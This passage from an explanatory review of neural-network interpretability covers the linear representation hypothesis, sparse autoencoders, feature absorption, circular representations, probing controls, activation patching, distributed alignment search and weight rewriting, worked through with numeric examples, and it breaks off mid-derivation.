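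Human tests can make units look more interpretable than they are. In earlier studies, people saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 83% of the time for units in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80% for a vision transformer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, where guessing should give 50%, probably because the weakly activating images showed them what the unit did not respond to. For their own comparison of six models, Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons.

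Splitting neurons into subunits doesn't produce one unit per concept either. Bağcı and colleagues processed each neuron separately and warn that subunits from different neurons may encode the same concept. *VisionLogic* (2025) also found, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, that one unit could pick out several visual concepts and that different units could share a concept.

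## Is a concept one direction, several directions or a curved shape?

A concept that has no neuron of its own may still have its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis claims that it does. In symbols, for an input *x*, the hypothesis is

*a*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + *f*₃(*x*)*d*₃ + …

Here *a*(*x*) is a layer's activation vector, each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f*(*x*) is its strength. Only the strengths change from one input to the next.

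The idea that a concept is one direction is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of an early language model. If this held in general, adding one fixed vector would turn any masculine word into its feminine counterpart. But how often such analogies work depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies and under 30% of a larger one.

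It is also unclear how many features the hypothesis covers. In its strong version, every feature a network uses has a direction, so one counterexample refutes it. If only some features have directions, as in the weak version, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

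The survey proposes making the claim about one feature at a time. The claim must specify the model, layer, feature, set of inputs and acceptable error. It is true if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* for which *W* × *a*(*x*) + *b* predicts the feature with an average error within that limit, where *a*(*x*) is the layer's activations on input *x*. The claim that the network uses the feature is separate and needs other tests.

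Whether a concept appears to be a single direction can depend on how researchers define it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello and found that it had a direction for who owned a disc. Linear classifiers that labelled discs "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer. Classifiers that labelled discs black or white had reached only 62% to 75%, which looked like evidence against a linear representation.

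### Calculating a direction from examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare average activations with and without the concept. Suppose that a red light adds (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons in a driving network, and a car ahead adds (0.6, 0.8). An experimenter collects eight images, half of them with a red light, and half of each group also shows a car:

| Images | With a red light | Without a red light |
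|---|---|---|
| Two with a car ahead | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Two without a car | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average of the four | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |

The difference between the averages is (1, 0), which is exactly what a red light adds. Researchers call this the difference of means.

Subtracting the averages works here because cars are equally common in both groups. On real roads, cars queue at red lights, so they would appear more often in the red-light images. If three of the four red-light images contain a car and only one of the other four does, the averages become (1.45, 0.6) and (0.15, 0.2), and the difference is (1.3, 0.4). This is the red-light vector plus half the car vector, so adding it to the activations for an empty road would also shift them towards those for a road with a car.

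A linear classifier, or probe, instead learns weights that separate the two groups. In this example, the weights (1, −0.75) give every image with a red light a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0, because the negative weight cancels a car's contribution.

However, the classifier's weights, (1, −0.75), point 37 degrees away from the vector that encodes a red light, (1, 0). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* distinguishes the vector that encodes a feature from the readout vector that recovers its strength, and the two differ whenever features overlap. Adding the classifier's weights to the activations would insert about 1.6 red lights and remove 0.9 of a car. So even in a network that satisfies the hypothesis perfectly, the best vector for detecting a red light may be the wrong one for inserting it.

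### A dictionary without labels

Both methods need examples that someone has already sorted by concept. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It calculates a strength for each entry in its dictionary, then uses the entries' directions to rebuild the activations:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the original activation vector and *x̂* the rebuilt one. The weights *e*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ determine the strength of entry *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *b* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the loss, averaged over many activations:

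loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy, so it is 0 for a perfect copy. The second term penalises the total strength of the active entries, which favours descriptions that use few of them. It multiplies each strength by the length of that entry's direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The number λ sets the trade-off between copying accuracy and a smaller penalty.

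In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or part of a word). The activations rebuilt from these entries captured at least 65% of the variance in the original activations.

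The features were not just copies of neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the features tested had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of a concept with its own direction is an entry in the largest dictionary whose strongest activations were almost all for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this entry had the highest average activation of any entry in each language. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

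The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement from the same week, describes how the model's answers focused on the bridge when researchers turned up the feature.

Researchers learned more from another feature, for errors in computer code, because they changed it in both directions. When the code was correct and they raised the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message. When the code had a misspelled variable and they set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

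These results show that a direction can control what a model writes. But the bridge experiment raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so it doesn't show how much the feature contributes at normal strengths. It also doesn't show whether the model has other representations of the bridge.

The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is also disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is usually unrelated to the bridge when it is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues report that the feature also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They argue that the strongest activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but it helps less if someone wants to redirect the feature,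 because the change would also apply to a text about Alcatraz that activates it weakly.

Researchers have since reported directions for many other concepts in other language models, including truthfulness, refusal and political perspective. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 447 new papers used the term in 2025 alone, and most of the work it reviews uses the hypothesis to justify linear methods rather than testing it. The mathematical arguments that training produces linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest ones in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. In one 28-layer model, classifiers and steering for six behaviours worked best at layer 15.

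Some facts that a model has learned don't seem to have a linear form. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether one linear formula could turn a model's representation of a country into its representation of the capital, or do the same for a company and its chief executive. The formula worked for relations whose two parts often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learned both kinds of relation well.

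### One San Francisco or eleven

The number of directions a concept has can depend on the size of the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues used three dictionaries to describe the same network. The smallest had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

The three dictionaries can all be correct despite the splitting, because they describe the concept at different levels of detail, much as a world map shows San Francisco as a dot and a street map shows its districts. The level of detail matters for editing, though, because someone who redirects one of the eleven features may leave the other ten connected to their old outputs.

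Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. Even in the largest, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. They linked such gaps to how often a concept appears in the training text. About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million working entries. A dictionary with *N* working entries had about an even chance of containing a concept that made up slightly less than 1 in *N* tokens. If that pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

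A network may represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, even without an entry for the city itself.

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because each training run starts from different random weights. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this finding. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) repeated an editing experiment with ten random starts on ResNet-18, a convolutional network that sorted photographs into ten classes. The entries could vary between runs, but suppressing the main feature for a class had a consistent effect on the network's answers. This suggests that the entries depend partly on the training run, so agreement between the effects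 of edits is better evidence about the network than agreement between the labels.

### Why "short" doesn't start with S

A more serious problem is that an entry can appear to represent a concept yet miss some of its clearest examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling because anyone can check which words start with S. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, they found an entry that was active for most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of these words it finds with how often it is right when active, was 0.81 out of 1. But the entry was inactive for "short", even though the model could spell it, and a separate entry for that word was active instead.

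The "short" entry carried the spelling information in place of the main entry. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing everything in the entry except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

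Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the penalty term in the loss. Suppose that "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" is the direction (0, 1). The word "short" then produces (1, 1), and two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Direction of the "short" entry | Active entries for the word "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (0, 1) | "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | 2λ |
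| Absorbed | (0.71, 0.71) | "Short" at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries represent other S words equally well, so the one with absorption has a lower loss. Each feature in this example has exactly one direction, but the dictionary with absorption has no reliable entry for "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect using artificial activations, which they built from four known, perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. They trained an autoencoder with four entries on these activations. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the entry for the more general feature became inactive whenever the specific one was present. The features were linear in both cases, so the autoencoder caused the error.

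They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Changing the dictionaries' size or sparsity didn't solve it. None of the dictionaries from the Gemma models identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear classifier. Someone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples may therefore do better without a dictionary.

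Absorption would produce exceptions in a rewiring experiment that are hard to predict. In the driving network, an entry for "red light" might be inactive for red arrows because a "red arrow" entry covers them. An engineer who connected the "red light" entry to "go" would find that the car still stopped at red arrows, and could wrongly conclude that the network represents red lights and red arrows separately.

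### Days on a circle

Some departures from a single direction seem to belong to the network itself. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that two language models, GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle. This makes sense for a concept that repeats, since Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1:

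Monday = (1, 0)

Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78)

Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97)

Thursday = (−0.90, 0.43)

and so on. A linear classifier can still identify each day. With the weights (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and every other day scores below 0, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday perfectly. An accurate classifier therefore doesn't rule out a circle. Nor would a list of dictionary entries reveal one, because a sparse autoencoder could cover the circle with seven separate entries, one for each day.

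The circle matters when someone tries to change the day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is well outside the circle and in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, so Thursday has moved backward. To advance every day by one, an experimenter has to rotate the activations by 51.4 degrees, which can't be done by adding the same vector to each day.

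Defenders of a broader linear hypothesis can reply that the circle lies in a flat plane, so the day of the week is a feature with two directions instead of one. An experimenter who knows the plane can swap Monday for Thursday by overwriting both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's and leaving the rest of the activation vector alone. But the circle does rule out the strong claim that each feature has a single direction and that the length along it measures the feature's strength, because a day of the week doesn't vary in strength.

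Other shapes are harder to describe in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists spirals that represent the numbers in two-digit addition in three language models and the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. In an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, the positions of items form concentric layers, like an onion's. The survey counts these as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis.

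### Keeping edits near natural activations

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) considers the shape of all natural activations together instead of the shape of one concept. Real inputs produce only some of the vectors that a layer could contain, and *MANCE* assumes that those vectors lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. An edit that moves an activation straight along a concept's direction can take it off this surface and disturb other information.

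One method removes a concept from activations in small steps. It first trains a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept and calculates which change would most affect the classifier's score. It then looks at the nearest activations produced by real inputs, finds the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the change along those directions. It also limits the length of each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours, which keeps the result close to activations that real inputs produce.

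Avitan and colleagues added their method to three earlier methods for removing concepts and tested it in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired 13 language models with three concepts, and the other 80 covered 40 face attributes in CLIP, each under two limits on damage to other information. Removal improved consistently, with minimal harm to the other concepts they measured. This supports keeping edits near natural activations, but it doesn't show that any particular concept has a curved representation.

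The procedure also suggests that a concept may have more than one direction. It trains a new classifier every eight rounds because a new one can find traces of the concept that the previous one missed. If all the information lay along one direction, removing that direction once would be enough. However, the leftover information might not affect the model's output.

### Towers on churches and petrol pumps

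The same feature can matter for one output and hardly at all for another. In the ResNet-18 experiments, Flovik found an entry that was often active for photographs of churches and of old petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. Flovik then edited the weights from the network's last 512 activations to its ten output classes:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|*c*|)

Here *c* is the component of the "tower" direction at the neuron that the weight reads from, and α is the strength of the edit. If *c* is 0.3, for example, the weight keeps 70% of its value when α is 1 and becomes 0 when α is 4. The edit is a lasting change to the readout, like the one in the driving network.

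Suppressing the tower feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but had little effect on its recognition of churches. Strengthening the feature improved recognition of petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network relies on the tower shape to recognise some older pumps, while churches have other cues, such as stained glass and steeples. Someone who tested only churches might have concluded that the network did not use the tower feature.

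Churches did depend heavily on a different entry, the main "church" feature. When Flovik suppressed it, the network's accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes. But these activations come just before the network's output, so the entry may be closer to the final classification than to any one visual cue. Earlier layers could still represent a church through several separate cues.

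Suppressing the tower feature also slightly improved recognition of chain saws. According to Flovik, the network had learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chain saw. But the editing formula weakens every weight that reads from the affected neurons, including those that carry other features in superposition, so some of the change could instead come from a feature that shares neurons with the tower feature.

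## How can one tell that a representation is used and not merely present?

A classifier can show that information is present in a network, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change it and watch the output. For example, a linear classifier could detect red lights perfectly from a neuron in the driving network whose outgoing weights are all 0, even though that neuron never affects the car. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction in GPT-2 Small that clearly separated sentences that begin "Mary and John" from sentences that begin "John and Mary", but changing the activations along it had no effect on the model's answers.

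### Can the classifier do the work itself?

Even the claim that information is present needs checking, because a powerful classifier can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of classifier to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a classifier can only memorise which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

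| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three classifiers perform about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the classifier relied on the intended information or on something else.

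Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a classifier that memorises.

Random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task. It also points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the classifiers read from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the classifier. No control task can show that a network uses what a classifier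 finds, because the neuron with outgoing weights of 0 would still pass.

### Copying an activation into another run

Activation patching tests use directly. To find which part of a language model matters for the location of a landmark, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activations of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and note its answer.
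3. Run the second sentence again, but overwrite that part's activations with the recorded ones, and see how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

The first run is the "clean" run and the second is the "corrupted" one. Suppose that the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. Then

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

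A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean result. The value depends on what is measured. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, these scores correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of 98%, 12% and 73%, and the same formula gives 0.71. If the experimenter records only whether the answer switched to "Paris", the patch counts as a complete success.

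*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure based on score differences, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way the input is corrupted can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers have used a form of patching called "causal tracing" to look for where language models recall facts.

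### Why removal and substitution can disagree

Experimenters can also copy in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The answers can differ. Suppose the driving network has two copies of "red", and the experimenter patches only one:

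| How "brake" combines the copies | Copying "red" into a green-light run | Copying "green" into a red-light run |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the larger | "Brake" rises from 0 to 1 | "Brake" stays at 1 |
| It takes the smaller | "Brake" stays at 0 | "Brake" falls from 1 to 0 |

In the first row, the patched copy is sufficient but not necessary, and in the second, it is necessary but not sufficient. Someone who ran only one of the two tests could therefore miss a real representation.

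Removal, which usually means setting activations to 0, measures something else again. Suppose that one neuron always produces 5, whatever the light, and that

brake = (red neuron) + (constant neuron) − 5

Setting the constant neuron to 0 lowers the "brake" output from 1 to −4 at a red light. But replacing its activation with the one from a green-light run changes nothing, because the neuron outputs 5 in both runs. The network therefore depends on the neuron's usual output, as removal shows, even though substitution shows that the neuron carries no information about the light.

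The library *reward-lens*, which helps researchers examine models that score other models' answers, can remove activations when no contrasting pair of inputs is available. Its description (*reward-lens*, 2026) warns that setting activations to zero takes them outside their normal range. Replacing an activation with its average is less disruptive, but the average can be unnatural too. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore treats a removal as a dose of change along a direction and checks whether the dose stays within the natural range.

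### When later layers compensate

A removal can also have a small effect because later layers make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small do this on sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed general training text, and found self-repair across several model families and sizes. Overall, it restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

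Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model scores the possible next words. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the number that supports the right answer, while everything else adds 8 to another number. The vector is (6, 8), with length 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the number for the right answer is 0.6, and each head contributes 0.3 of it. Without one head, the vector is (3, 8), with length about 8.5, and the number for the right answer is 0.35 after rescaling. The remaining head's contribution has risen from 0.3 to 0.35, although its output before rescaling is the same.

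The other mechanism involves a small number of neurons. Late layers often lower the score of the leading answer. After a removal, they can lower it less, which offsets some of the damage.

*The Hydra Effect* found that models can compensate for a removed part even when trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training. This self-repair therefore isn't simply a side effect of such methods. Because other parts may compensate, a removal that barely changes the output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the removed part.

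### Searching for a variable

Patching part of a network shows whether that part affects the output, but researchers often also want to know which variable it represents. To find out, they can write down an algorithm that the network might follow and test whether changes to the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose a network receives four items and must answer yes if the statements "the first two items match" and "the last two items match" are both true or both false, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm stores the truth of each statement as a variable, then compares the two variables. For "dog, dog, cat, cat", both statements are true, so the answer is yes. If an experimenter changes only the first variable to false during this run, the answer becomes no. If some part of the network plays the role of that variable, copying that part's activity from a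 run on "dog, bird, cat, cat", where the first statement is false, into the run on "dog, dog, cat, cat" should also make the network answer no.

Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm.

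The part that plays the variable's role may be a direction rather than a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for it by training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's, without changing the network's own weights. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

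patched activation = *b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*)*v*

where *b* is the activation in the current run and *a* is the one in the other run. This replaces the component along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

The original experiments found perfect matches for a simple equality relation and for lexical entailment, where one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But the representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the two words, so even a perfect match doesn't prove that the variable is the smallest unit the network uses.

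### A pathway that is normally dormant

The training rewards any direction that produces the right answers, including one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output by way of three neurons. The neurons produce (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third)

The first neuron tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the activations for 1 with those for 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch therefore produces the same output as an input of 5 without changing the neuron that normally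 carries the input.

No input to this network could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second neuron is always 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites Grant and colleagues, who found more generally that interventions can push activations outside the range a network normally produces and activate hidden pathways.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To choose the right name, the model relies on a signal about which name came first. The researchers trained one direction to carry this signal in the residual stream and another in a nearby MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each word's vector separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect later layers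 or the model's output.

They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much this reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the two names tied.

| What they copied | MLP layer: fall in lead | MLP layer: answers switched | Residual stream: fall in lead | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
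| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is whatever can't affect the layer's output. No part of the residual stream is cut off from everything that follows, so there the disconnected part is whatever three important later heads can't read. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but made little difference in the residual stream. Copying the whole MLP layer even slightly increased the right name's lead. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP layer is an illusion, while the one in the residual stream is a real representation of name order.

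Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and criticise the test. They apply it to the third neuron in the three-neuron network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. The output doesn't change if the second neuron falls by 1 and the third rises by 2, so the test counts part of the third neuron's direction as disconnected. Without that part, patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway fails the test.

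They also consider a 4.2% rate of switched answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal. Three parts that each removed almost half of the lead would together reliably switch the answer.

The reply is right that a direction isn't proven false just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. But there is other evidence against the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the method doesn't need anything the layer has learned. The two sides may also disagree less than their titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues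 (2024).

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose the simpler check of comparing the trained direction's effect with that of copying all the activations at the same place. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way. Suppose that the input changes only the first of two numbers, by 1, and the output depends only on the second. Copying both numbers has no effect, because patching along (0.71, 0.71) raises the output by 0.5 and patching along (0.71, −0.71) lowers it by 0.5. The first direction looks important only if the experimenter patches it alone.

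In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output changed the verdict on a film review three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the full replacement instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 overshoots somewhat, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the full replacement. This larger effect isn't evidence that the direction isolates name order more cleanly, though it doesn't make the direction false either.

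### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally considers only rotations, which assumes that the network encodes variables linearly. Some variables may be encoded nonlinearly, which is a reason to allow more complicated maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. The network must also be large enough for its parts to be arranged in the same order as the algorithm's steps.

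The first assumption means that the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the algorithm's answer and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The map does the computation, much as the powerful classifier did on the random tags.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the names task, nonlinear maps reached almost perfect accuracy for language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favour linear maps here, but say they can't justify the preference formally.

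The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, so testing on new examples is essential. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which trained and tested a direction on a single pair of facts. But passing such a test isn't enough to show that a representation is used. The suspicious MLP direction in GPT-2 still had its effect on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

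### Controls for a convincing claim

Suppose an experimenter swaps "red" for "green" along some direction and the car drives on. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If it does, the car may be reacting to the size of the disturbance. The random change has to be scaled up to match the size of the swap, because copying activations along a random direction would barely move them. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by only about 0.03. A trained direction can also easily outperform random ones, so it helps to repeat the whole search in a network with random weights.

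The experimenter should also make a substitution that ought to change nothing, such as copying the activations from an image of one red light to an image of another in different weather. If the car no longer brakes, the patch has carried over something besides the colour of the light. In the landmark example, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" should leave the answer at "Paris".

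Finally, the experimenter needs to measure outputs that shouldn't depend on the concept. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained on one pair of facts may just make the model return the other sentence's answer. Such a patch could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", which would look like a change of location. To check, the experimenter could apply the same patch to "The Eiffel Tower is made of". If the model answers "Rome" instead of "iron", the patch has inserted a word rather than changed the location the model gives the tower.

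## Can a visual cue be rewired to another output in an image network?

A lasting change to a layer's weights can affect more than the cue it targets. The edited driving network, for example, accelerated towards the brake lights of the car in front. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), by Bau, Liu and colleagues, describes a way to make such a change while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. They developed the method for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic pictures of things such as churches or faces. Other researchers have since applied it to image classifiers and to facts in language models.

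### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues treat a layer's weights, *W*, as a memory. The input vector is a key, *k*, and multiplying it by the weights retrieves a value, *v* = *Wk*. In an image network, each position in the picture has its own key, and similar things in different pictures, such as the heads of different horses, tend to have similar keys. Changing the value stored under one key should therefore change the output wherever a similar key occurs.

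This would be easy if the keys were all perpendicular, because changing the value under one key would leave the others alone. But a layer with 512 inputs has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, so real keys overlap. The method assumes that training has found the best compromise, which is the set of weights that minimises the total squared error over all the stored keys and values:

Σ‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖²

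Suppose the layer should return a new value *v*\* for the key *k*\*, and let its new weights be *W*′ = *W* + *D*. Because *W* already minimises the total error, adding *D* increases that error by exactly Σ‖*Dk*ᵢ‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs. The best edit minimises this increase while satisfying *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*.

The solution follows from looking at one row of *D* at a time. A row *d* contributes Σ(*d* · *k*ᵢ)² to the disturbance, which equals *d*ᵀ*Cd*, where *C* = Σ*k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ records how strongly the inputs occur together. The new value fixes *d* · *k*\* but leaves *d* free to move in any direction perpendicular to *k*\*. At the minimum, no such move reduces the disturbance, so the gradient, 2*Cd*, has to point along *k*\*. This makes *d* a multiple of *C*⁻¹*k*\*. Collecting the multiples for all the rows in a vector Λ gives

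*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

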